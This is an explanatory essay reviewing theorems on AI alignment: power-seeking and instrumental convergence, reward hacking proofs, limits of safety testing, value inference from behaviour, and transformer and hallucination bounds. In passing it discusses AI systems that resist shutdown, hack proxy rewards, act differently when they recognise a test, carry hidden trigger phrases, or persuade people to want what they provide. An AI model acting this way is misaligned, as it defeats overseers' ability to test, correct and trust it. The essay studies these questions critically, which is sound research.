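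Gallow finds two other biases besides the one towards choices that allow more choices later. Sia tends to favour options that leave less to chance. The best option usually has an extreme value, and a gamble's value is less often extreme because it is an average over many outcomes. She also tends to keep her present desires, at least in simple cases. Suppose she would choose prize a if she changed her desires, but could choose between a and b if she kept them. She may also care whether her desires change, so there are three possible outcomes. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. This is compatible with Gallow's result, which is about how often an agent would keep its desires, not whether it must.

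None of these biases is a preference for survival or resources as such. Gallow illustrates this with Russian roulette. In each round, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With at most ten rounds, she can plan to stop in any one of them or never stop, which makes 11 plans. If all the plans are equally likely, the chance that she pulls the trigger at least once is 10 in 11. She keeps more options open by risking death, whereas a Pac-Man player does so by staying alive.

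Gallow also points out that agents may care about how they reach an outcome. For example, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by acquiring advanced technology first. A bias towards an action also doesn't make that action likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't choose either.

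In a reply to critics, Gallow said that they should direct their objections at his way of spreading probability over desires, and asked which distribution they would use instead. Anyone who relies on Turner's theorem to predict an AI's behaviour has to answer the same question, because "most goals" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to weight the goals. For prediction, the weights have to reflect how often training produces each goal.

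### From useful power to catastrophic power

Agents that would benefit from power may still not pursue it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

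Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's future needs the claim that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, while the theorems concern things like keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. He also objects that the theorems use simple tools, which don't even capture human thinking, to model agents capable of defeating humanity, and that the modelled agents lack moral motivation. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) extends the criticism to leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis and finds none that supports a strong enough version. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that such arguments need an account of what it means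 to promote a goal, and argues that the existing accounts don't support the dangerous version either.

These criticisms show that the theorems don't prove a prediction of catastrophe, but Turner and colleagues never claimed they did. Thorstad allows that the theorems may still show that developers have to use some judgement when choosing what to reward. Because an arbitrary reward function can so easily favour staying on, developers also can't assume that an AI will accept shutdown just because nobody gave it a reason to resist.

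*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to Bostrom. It finds some truth in his thesis but argues that the thesis often can't predict behaviour, because in many situations none of the agent's options gives it more power than the others in the relevant sense. For example, if one action leads to a choice between A and B and another to a choice between C and D, each action is optimal for 12 of the 24 possible rankings of the four outcomes. The thesis is more informative when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any of the four outcomes, with no added disadvantage, would never do worse than one limited to two of them. So the thesis is most useful in the situations that worry people most, though judging how likely those situations are requires other evidence.

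### Does hardness carry over to a moving target?

Shimi's second comparison concerns Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become a poor guide once people optimise it. For example, some universities have rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. Alignment researchers use the law to argue that an AI trained on an approximation of what people want will end up doing something else. Shimi used a reduction to answer the possible objection that people's values change, so there is nothing fixed to approximate. He argued that a fixed target is easier to hit than a moving one, so if the fixed problem is hard, the moving one must be too. He acknowledged that people dispute whether the moving problem is harder.

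This reduction must work for every fixed-target problem. That is easy if a "moving" target is allowed to stay still, because a fixed target is then a special case. But the reduction can fail if the target moves in a helpful way. For example, a single guess at a secret number from 1 to 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of being right if the number is fixed, but is always right if the number changes to match the guess. An AI that persuaded people to want whatever it provided would succeed in this sense, so the definition of success has to exclude such cases. A moving target may also give the AI extra information, for example if people correct it whenever their wishes change.

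The argument also needs a proof that the fixed problem is hard. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem of this kind in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare the true reward function with a proxy that the AI optimises. The pair is hackable if one policy scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward than another. If policies may include random choices, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score.

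"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a cleaning robot. The true reward is the number of rooms it cleans out of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot can only pick a fixed set of rooms, the proxy is unhackable, meaning that no change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. This no longer holds if the robot can choose rooms at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both measures, while cleaning each room with probability 0.4 averages 0.8 on the proxy and 1.2 on the true reward, so the proxy gives the higher score to the policy that cleans fewer rooms on average.

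The proof uses randomness in a similar way. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on a best policy and a worst one. Tossing a weighted coin to choose between these two can match any other policy's average score. If the weight that matches a policy's score on the proxy differs from the weight that matches its score on the true reward, a coin weighted halfway between them will beat that policy on one measure and lose to it on the other. For an unhackable proxy, the two weights must therefore be equal for every policy, so the proxy and the true reward rank all policies alike. This version assumes that the AI can toss the coin once and remember the result. Skalse and colleagues give a separate proof for policies without memory.

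The problem remains even if we look only at policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. Limiting the AI to a finite list of policies helps, because there is then always an informative proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward but can't be hacked.

The theorem also supports a limited version of Shimi's argument. If people's values change enough to alter their ranking of policies, no informative proxy can match both the old ranking and the new one. An informative proxy that stays fixed will therefore be hackable before the change, after it, or both. The argument doesn't cover a proxy that people update as their values change.

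Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked, and say their definition is arguably too strict. It treats even the smallest disagreement between the proxy and the true reward as hacking. It also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but well on the true reward, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change, even though training is very unlikely to find them.

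*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition. A proxy must be correlated with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and it is hackable only if optimising it leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. If the base policy cleans each room half the time, the attic-and-bedroom proxy isn't hackable, because optimising it gets at least two rooms clean, while the base policy averages 1.5. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a similar definition and proves that its repaired reward function isn't hackable.

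### Ruling out an argument but not its conclusion

The last of Shimi's comparisons involves theorems that rule out a type of argument. The best known are barriers to settling whether P equals NP. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every program an oracle, a device that answers certain questions in a single step. They constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. Many proofs, including Turing's proof about halting, still work if every program can consult the same oracle, whichever one it is. No proof of this kind can show that P differs from NP, because it would also apply with the first oracle, where they are equal. The second oracle likewise rules out any proof of this kind that P equals NP.

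Theorists have found two more such barriers. Barriers let a theorist reject many proposed proofs quickly, by asking how each one gets around them. They don't show which answer is right, or that it can't be proved.

Shimi thinks Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, plays a similar role. It is a reply to people who expect a highly capable AI to realise what its makers meant and act accordingly, because an AI could understand what they meant without caring about it.

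If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores a chess program gives to positions, the program searches as deeply as before but tries to lose. So the ability to search doesn't by itself show that a program will try to win. Bostrom allows for exceptions, since some goals may require a minimum of intelligence, but these don't support the claim that competence alone produces good goals.

The orthogonality thesis is less precise than the barriers in complexity theory. Baker, Gill and Solovay proved a theorem about mathematically defined classes, whereas nobody has defined "arguments from competence" as carefully. The chess program keeps its goal in a separate place where a programmer can change it, while training shapes a neural network's abilities and any goals together. The thesis doesn't block an argument that a particular training method produces good goals, because that argument doesn't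 rely on competence alone. Thorstad points to evidence that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements. This is evidence that they understand morality, but showing that they are also motivated by it would require a further argument about training.

The orthogonality thesis does not imply that an AI's goals will be drawn at random from all possible goals. Gallow assumes random goals only for the sake of argument. He finds it reasonable to think that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the countless other possible desires.

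## What can tests, examples and feedback never settle?

Nobody knows in advance which goals training will produce, so developers have to look for evidence by testing a system, watching how people behave, or asking people what they want. Each source has limits that come from missing information, so a faster computer can't remove them.

### Searching for one bad input

Suppose a network takes n binary inputs and fails on exactly one of the 2ⁿ combinations, with each equally likely to be the one. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs has at most a q/2ⁿ chance of finding the failing combination in q tests.

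Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't improve the odds, because every result is "no failure" until the tester hits the bad input. The tester might as well list all q inputs in advance, and the chance that the list includes the bad one is at most q/2ⁿ. The same bound holds for random tests, since picking them at random is equivalent to picking one such list at random.

For n = 100, a quadrillion tests would have less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of finding the bad input. A secret trigger phrase of 16 random keyboard characters would be even harder to find.

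The bound assumes the tester knows nothing about where the failure is. In practice, someone who plants a trigger may choose a memorable phrase, and accidental failures often affect many similar inputs. A tester who can guess such patterns will do better than the bound, but only by using information from outside the tests.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Failures that are spread over many inputs are easier to detect. Suppose a system fails on a random input with probability p, and each test draws an input independently from the same distribution as real use. All q tests then pass with probability (1 − p)^q, which is close to e^(−pq). If p is one in a million, this probability falls to 5% after about three million tests. So if three million tests all pass, we can rule out a failure rate of one in a million or more with 95% confidence.

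If a system passes three million randomly drawn tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than once per million prompts. The 95% means that a less reliable system would pass all the tests at most 5% of the time, not that this system has a 95% chance of being that reliable. A single failure raises the number of tests required to about 4.7 million, and ruling out a rate of one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high for a service that answers 100 million prompts a day, since it would fail about 100 times daily.

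Developers usually fix the failures they find, so they also want to know how likely they are to encounter a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) studies this problem, aiming to certify when a system is safe to release. It counts a failure as unseen if existing fixes would not address it. For example, a developer who has guarded against accidental database deletions may then discover that the system leaks private information.

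A much older method, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, uses test results to estimate the chance of encountering a kind of failure that nobody has seen. If a million tests turn up five kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is roughly five in a million. The estimate doesn't show how harmful the new kind would be.

### When real inputs differ from test inputs

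These calculations all assume that test inputs resemble real ones. Suppose one kind of input makes up one in 100 million test inputs but a tenth of real use, perhaps because a company has built the model into a new product. There is about a 97% chance that three million tests will include no inputs of this kind.

Two models could handle everything else perfectly and differ only on the rare kind, which model A always gets right and model B always gets wrong. If the tests miss the rare kind, both models get identical results, although A never fails in real use and B fails 10% of the time. Any failure rate estimated from those results is therefore wrong by at least five percentage points for one of the models, whatever the statistical method.

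*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a general version of this. Let δ be the probability, in real use, of a hidden context in which the model behaves differently, and let L be the resulting difference in harm. If the expected number of tests that hit this context is small enough, any estimate from randomly drawn tests has an average error of at least 5δL/24 for some model. In the example, where δ is 0.1 and L is 1, that is about two percentage points. Choosing the tests adaptively doesn't remove the problem, but access to the model's internals can.

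The extreme case is a model that can recognise a test, which Aaronson worries about. If the model behaves differently only when it is not being tested, ε is zero and no number of tests will reveal the difference.

Testers can still get a guarantee if they can limit how much the two distributions differ. Lee and colleagues made a similar assumption in their work on learning from positive examples. If no kind of input is more than 100 times as common in real use as in the tests, the real failure rate is at most 100 times the rate in the tests. Three million tests without a failure then support a limit of one in 10,000 on the real failure rate. In the example above, the rare kind is ten million times as common in real use, so the tests support no useful limit. An attacker who keeps sending one rare prompt can make the ratio as large as they like.

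A limited release lets developers test on samples of real use, which keeps the distribution of test inputs close to the distribution of inputs in use. This works only until the users or their habits change.

### Predicting the untested cases

Nobody can test every input, so people have to generalise from the ones they have tested. The no-free-lunch theorems, proved in the 1990s largely by David Wolpert, compare methods of generalising. In the version for learning, if every possible function is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on inputs they haven't seen, which is 50% for functions with yes-or-no outputs.

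Take a function with three binary inputs, and suppose a learner has seen its output for six of the eight combinations. In all six, the output equals the first input. The learner must now predict the outputs for 110 and 111. One method follows the pattern and predicts 1 for both, while another deliberately reverses it and predicts 0 for both. Four functions fit the data:

| True outputs for 110 and 111 | Correct when following the pattern | Correct when reversing it |
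|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Both methods, like any other, get half their predictions right on average over all the functions that fit the data. For each unseen input, we can pair each of these functions with the one that differs from it only on that input. Whatever a method predicts for that input, it is right for exactly one function in each pair.

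The usual reply is that the theorem averages over all possible worlds, most of which have no structure. With ten binary inputs there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ of these, or less than one in 10²⁷⁷, can be described in 100 bits or fewer in any given programming language. Nearly all the others look like records of coin tosses, which nobody expects to predict.

If the world does have patterns, some methods are better than others. Suppose the function in the table that continues the pattern has a probability of 70% and each of the others has 10%. Predictions that follow the pattern are then right 80% of the time, and predictions that reverse it are right 20% of the time.

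The theorem shows that every learner needs some assumption about which functions are likely, and that the observations can't supply it. A common choice is Occam's razor, the assumption that simpler explanations are more likely. The theorem gives no reason to think that learning fails in practice. A similar gap between training data and unseen cases underlies some lower bounds on false statements by language models.

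### What a person wants and how a person errs

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a case where this assumption doesn't help. The paper considers inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI watches what people do and infers a reward function that represents what they want. This would be fairly straightforward if people always chose the best means to their ends, but they make systematic mistakes, so the AI must also infer how they err.

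Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all the person's skills and biases. The AI is given only the behaviour. They assume it is given what the person would do in every situation, to rule out the problem of too few observations.

Suppose Ben buys a lottery ticket every week. He may want money and overestimate his chance of winning, or he may know the odds and enjoy the anticipation. He may even want to avoid both money and enjoyment, but always pick the option that is worst by his own standards. With a suitable model of how he turns goals into choices, each explanation predicts all his behaviour equally well. But to help Ben, an AI should warn him about the odds in the first case, buy him a ticket in the second and take away his savings in the third.

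Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

An AI that doesn't know the reward function can lose a lot of reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever an AI does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. For example, suppose an AI must press one of two buttons, each worth anything from −1 to 1 to Ben, without knowing their values. The largest possible loss is 2, which happens when the AI presses a button worth −1 and the other is worth 1. The AI can do no better than toss a coin, which gives an expected loss of 1 in that case.

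Occam's razor should exclude far-fetched explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation, and they find that three absurd ones are among the simplest:

- Ben wants nothing, and behaves as he does regardless.
- Ben wants to do exactly what he does at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
- Ben wants to avoid exactly what he does at each moment, and always makes the worst choice.

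The three absurd explanations are simple because each can be built from the simplest explanation of Ben's behaviour. A few lines added to the shortest program for that explanation apply its planner to its reward function, which gives the behaviour. A few more lines turn the behaviour into one of the absurd explanations. None of the three can therefore be much longer than the simplest explanation.

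A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify the strength of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, since nobody has a mathematical definition of "sensible". Their evidence is that cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree, and change their minds, about which choices are rational. The sensible explanation therefore seems to contain information that is not in Ben's behaviour.

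The proof that simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite doesn't rely on the conjecture. If Ben's reward function and his planner both change sign, his behaviour stays the same, and the program is only a few characters longer. All this assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single character long.

People do work out what others want every day. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, which the two call normative assumptions. Some of these may be simple. "People want something" excludes the first absurd explanation, "people sometimes make mistakes" excludes the second, and "people usually choose better than chance" excludes the third, along with the reversed version of the sensible one. Many wrong explanations remain,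 such as one that treats Ben's overestimate of his chances as a taste for risk. But Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason for despair, and mention a promising method that first assumes people are roughly rational, then adjusts for their systematic errors.

The AI could also ask Ben what he wants. In the formal model, his answer is just more behaviour, and for anything he might want, some planner would produce the same answer. But an AI that assumes people usually mean what they say can learn a lot from the answer, and this assumption is much weaker than a full theory of human values. Evidence from inside the brain might also help, because two explanations can predict the same behaviour but describe different mental processes. Someone would still have to decide which processes count as wanting.

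The theorem therefore rules out deriving human values from behaviour without other assumptions. Developers who build in assumptions about people can still learn values from behaviour, but they can't use the same behaviour to prove those assumptions right.

### How much do people and AI systems have to tell each other?

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) examines how much people need to say to tell an AI what they value. It models this as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents begin with different beliefs and private knowledge, then exchange messages and update their beliefs.

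The agents succeed if, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. Here ε is the tolerance and δ is the permitted probability of failure. In the basic model, the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

Nayebi's general lower bound states that there exist objectives, sets of states and starting beliefs for which any method of communication must exchange

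Ω(MN² log(1/ε))

bits. The symbol Ω means "at least some fixed multiple of this, once the numbers are large enough".

A proof in an earlier version of the paper, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), gives each agent a private whole number from 1 to 2ⁿ and makes the objective the sum of these numbers, divided by 2ⁿ⁺¹. To agree on the sum, two agents who already know everyone else's numbers must each learn roughly what the other's number is, and each bit at best halves the possible range. With t bits, the probability of agreement is at most 2ε × 2ᵗ, so agreeing with probability at least 1 − δ takes at least log₂((1 − δ)/2ε) bits. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is six bits. The proof then multiplies this minimum by the number of pairs of agents, N(N − 1)/2, and by the number of objectives.

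Multiplying by the number of pairs appears to be a mistake, because one message can help many pairs at once. Suppose 100 agents choose one of themselves as coordinator. The other 99 each send their number, rounded to 13 bits, and the coordinator sends each of them the total, rounded to 20 bits. All 100 agents then agree on the objective to within 0.01. This takes about 3,300 bits, whereas counting six bits for each of the 4,950 pairs gives 29,700.

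The coordinator's method needs roughly N log(N/ε) bits, so this objective doesn't require N² bits, and the method's advantage grows with the number of agents. The two-agent argument does show that each agent must send some information about its own number, but this supports a lower bound proportional to N, not N². Some other objective might need N² bits.

Nayebi's main conclusion, that encoding "all human values" is intractable, depends on M, the number of objectives, so this problem doesn't affect it. But with 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and ε = 0.01, the formula gives only about 66 million bits, or eight megabytes, even with the N² factor. The total becomes unmanageable only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for example if every state of the world needs its own objective.

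The objectives in the proof are also unrelated, so an AI learns nothing about the others from a message about one. Human values overlap much more. Someone who objects to theft will probably object to fraud, so an AI can guess the second objection from the first. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, the lower bound leaves out structure that real learners can use.

A stronger bound applies to a narrower class of conversations, in which each bit can change the agents' beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents first establish common starting beliefs in a particular way. These agents may need Ω(MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))) bits, where D is the smallest number of states for any objective and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. Nayebi also gives a method by which perfectly rational agents always eventually agree,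 using a number of messages that grows in proportion to D.

Agents with limited computing power have to learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. If two agents disagree only about a very rare event, they may need a huge number of samples to notice, just as testers do with a rare failure. These results show that some rare disagreements will go undetected with a limited number of samples or bits, but not that every large state space contains one or that an AI will exploit it. Nayebi's conclusion from them that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces is therefore too strong.

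Nayebi also calculates that two agents with limited computing power could need about 10 to the power of 19 trillion steps to reach even loose agreement on a single objective. This figure is an upper limit for one method, so a better method might be much faster.

To avoid these burdens, Nayebi proposes that people agree on a small set of values instead of specifying all of them. They could delegate some decisions, or reveal their preferences gradually, as each becomes relevant. One candidate value is corrigibility, meaning roughly that an AI accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi also recommends concentrating on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous, using adversarial tests and setting a separate tolerance and failure probability for each situation.

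These proposals make sense even to someone who rejects the N² factor. But they require people to know which situations are dangerous, and tests may not reveal this. The orthogonality thesis also implies that an AI that agrees with people about the scores may still not act on them.

### A limit that more computing power would remove

A developer might want to predict how many mistakes a model will make when it answers a request it should handle safely, such as one for help with a weapon. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that this number is hard to compute even from a complete table showing which tokens each safe response contains. This limit is therefore computational, unlike the limits on testing and on inferring values.

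One analysis treats the model as a learner that builds its response one token at a time. At each step it predicts whether a token belongs to the safest response, then receives the correct answer. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that even the best possible learner can be forced to make. Suppose there are 100 candidate responses, each containing a different single token. A learner that predicts "no" until it is wrong makes at most one mistake, because that mistake identifies the safest response, so the dimension is 1. If the candidates are instead all 128 subsets of seven tokens, all seven predictions could be wrong, and the dimension is 7.

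Spelda and Stritecky rely on a theorem that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this dimension to within a constant factor. The proof assumes a randomised form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the result would be unproven if the recent claimed refutations of that hypothesis are correct.

A rough limit on the number of mistakes is easy to find. If the learner always goes with the majority of the responses that are still possible, each mistake eliminates at least half of them. With a million safe responses, it makes at most 19 mistakes. It is hard to find out whether the best guarantee is, say, 3 mistakes or 12.

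The dimension also gives little information about how a particular language model will behave, because it describes the best possible learner. It counts departures from one ideal response, so a harmless answer in different words would be scored as having many mistakes.

This unpredictability offers little protection against attackers. Spelda and Stritecky see a benefit in it because attackers can't compute the dimension either, so they may find it hard to make a model fail in a predictable way. But an attacker doesn't need to predict the number of mistakes. One working prompt is enough, and attackers can look for it by trial and error. Spelda and Stritecky cite an automated search for strings of text that make models comply with harmful requests, and note that such prompts often work on several models.

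## Do theorems show that language models must fail at some tasks?

Other theorems are about what language models can do, rather than what people can find out about them. If these models had to fail at complex work, companies could not rely on them for it, and some fears about very capable AI would be misplaced. Researchers have based arguments for such limits on the models' design, gaps in their training data, and the difficulty of learning to behave like a person.

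### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A threshold gate takes several bits and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1. With five inputs and k = 3, for example, it takes a majority vote. A threshold circuit connects many of these gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates polynomial in the input length.

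Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume that the transformer stores each number in at most about log n bits for an input of n tokens. The limit on depth comes from the transformer's fixed number of layers, each of which processes all positions in the text at the same time. This parallelism makes it practical to train very large models, and Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any equally parallel design has similar limits.

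Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a prompt lists n swaps, such as "cups 2 and 5", and asks where the ball ends up. A person would follow the ball through the swaps one at a time. A parallel method can combine each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement of the cups, then combine neighbouring rearrangements, and so on. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds still grows with n, but a language model has the same number of layers however long the prompt is.

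This task is as hard as any in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of simple two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log n. Most theorists expect some problems in NC¹ to lie outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no single transformer can find the ball in one pass for lists of every length.

However, a transformer with 100 layers could carry out 20 rounds if each round needed only five layers. So the theorem doesn't rule out a transformer that is right about every list of a million swaps, which may be more than its context window can hold. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their negative results apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and that their model doesn't cover a transformer that reads its own earlier output, as language models do when they write.

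### Writing the steps down

A model can solve the cup problem by writing down the ball's position after each swap. Each new position depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so no step is difficult. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), the same two researchers worked out how much such notes help, depending on their length:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can compute |
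|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need memory proportional to log n, enough for a few counters |
| About n | Every task that needs only a fixed number of possible states, such as the five cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal show that polynomially many steps are enough for every problem in P by building a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The transformer looks up earlier tokens by number, turning each number x into the direction of the list (x, 1, −x, −1). Two such directions coincide only if the numbers are equal, so attention can find the matching token. But for 1,000 and 1,001, the score falls short of a perfect match by only about half a trillionth, so the transformer needs more numerical precision as the text gets longer. An ordinary computer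 can also simulate each step of a transformer in polynomial time, so a transformer that takes polynomially many steps can solve only problems in P.

The construction also uses an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. A polynomial number of steps can also be large. Merrill and Sabharwal show that, for an input of n tokens, about n² steps are enough to decide whether a route along one-way links connects two points. For 10,000 tokens, that means writing about 100 million tokens. They consider computations this long impractical for a large model. If the number of steps is unlimited, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports.

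A small experiment in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows the benefit of written steps. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told to give only the number, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. The TC⁰ theorem does not explain the first model's mistake, because threshold gates are very good at counting. Kalai and colleagues point instead to the fact that such models receive the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters.

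### Must agents fail beyond some complexity?

Sikka and Sikka (2025) draw a much broader conclusion in *Hallucination Stations*. They estimate that a model performs about N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. A small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token prompt they tried, whatever the question. Their theorem is that a language model, or an agent based on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" if the prompt contains a task "of complexity O(n³) or higher", where n is less than N. The proof relies on the 1965 time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time.

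The time hierarchy theorem is correct, and no program can finish a task that needs more operations than it can perform. But one pass takes roughly N² × d operations, and a model makes another pass for each token it writes. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is listing every string of k tokens from a set of two. The list has 2ᵏ entries, so it soon becomes too long to print as k grows, but writing the next entry is as easy as counting.

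Another of their examples, multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, fails even for a single pass. The usual method takes n³ multiplications, but a prompt that contains both tables has at least 2n² tokens, so the model performs at least 4n⁴ operations. For n = 100, the model performs at least 400 million operations, and the usual method takes a million multiplications. So the model can't be short of operations in the way Sikka and Sikka suppose, though it may still get the answer wrong.

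They also conclude that agents can't check each other's work on such tasks, because checking would take at least as long as doing the task. This is false for multiplying tables. A checker can pick a random column of zeros and ones, multiply it by the claimed product, and see whether multiplying it by the second table and then the first gives the same result. This takes about 3n² multiplications and misses a wrong product at most half the time. Twenty independent checks will all miss it less than once in a million times.

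In a similar example about the travelling salesman problem, Sikka and Sikka estimate that confirming the shortest trip through 20 cities means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes, but this holds only if the checker can't use shortcuts. A standard algorithm from 1962, which stores the best way to visit each subset of the cities, needs about 400 million steps, far fewer than the number of operations the Llama model performs on 17 tokens.

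An agent can do this arithmetic outside the model by writing and running a short program, whose operations don't count towards the model's N² × d. Sikka and Sikka concede that several models working together can do more than one, and they mention systems that combine models with other software. They say only that "intuitively" they don't believe reasoning models escape the limit. One of their reasons is that each pass remains as simple as before, but Merrill and Sabharwal's result shows that many simple passes can solve problems that one pass can't.

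Their other reason, that models can't write enough tokens, is better. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, and a model may not be able to write them all. It would then fail to complete the task, but it wouldn't have to say anything false, because it could print a program that lists the moves or say that the answer is too long.

### Birthdays that appear only once

A model can also make false statements because it lacks information. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a lower bound on how often this happens, and Kalai and colleagues later generalised it. The bound applies to base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants.

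If 20% of the birthday statements in a model's training data are about people whose birthday appears there only once, then the next birthday statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone new. This estimate uses Turing and Good's method for estimating unseen kinds of failure. When the next statement is added to the old ones, it is about someone new exactly when its person appears only once in the whole collection. Every statement in the collection is equally likely to have come last, so the chance that the last one is about someone new is the share of statements whose person appears only once.

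The proof also requires calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. For language models, the proof needs only a weak version. The statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability, called favoured statements, must make up the same share of the model's output as of real text.

Now suppose there are a million people, each with one true birthday and 364 false ones, so that there are 364 million possible false statements. A favoured statement is one to which the model gives a probability of more than 1 in 364 million. Suppose also that the model favours only statements it saw in training, which make up 80% of real text. The bound then follows in three steps:

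1. Because the model is calibrated, favoured statements make up 80% of its output, and the other 20% consists of statements it doesn't favour.
2. At most a million of the statements it doesn't favour are true, and each has a probability of at most 1 in 364 million. Together they make up at most 1/364 of the output, or about 0.3%.
3. So at least 19.7% of the model's output is false.

The model can't avoid these errors by favouring dates for people who don't appear in its training data. The data don't show which dates are right, so the model would favour about 364 false statements for every true one. If it favoured every date for these people, the false statements' share of its output would exceed these people's share of the population. These people's share is usually above 20%, because people who don't appear in the data tend to be those whom texts rarely mention.

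Base models tend to be calibrated because their training rewards better predictions. Suppose the statements a model favours made up 90% of its output but only 80% of real text. The model would then predict text better if it gave those statements slightly less probability and all others slightly more. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and less so afterwards.

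The full theorem of Kalai and colleagues covers models that answer questions, and it includes a correction for chance. With probability at least 99%, the error rate for birthdays is at least

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, N is the number of examples and δ is the gap in calibration. If s is 20% and δ is zero, this gives 7.7% for a million examples and 18.9% for a billion. The bound can't be improved much, because they also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is hardly above s when N is large.

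The original theorem would have given no information about birthdays. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. A birthday has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones, so the amount subtracted is 300/364, or more than 80%. The bound is more useful for facts with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why. *Innovation* (2026) adds that one version of the bound gives no information once the training data are too large compared with the number of possible statements they leave out.

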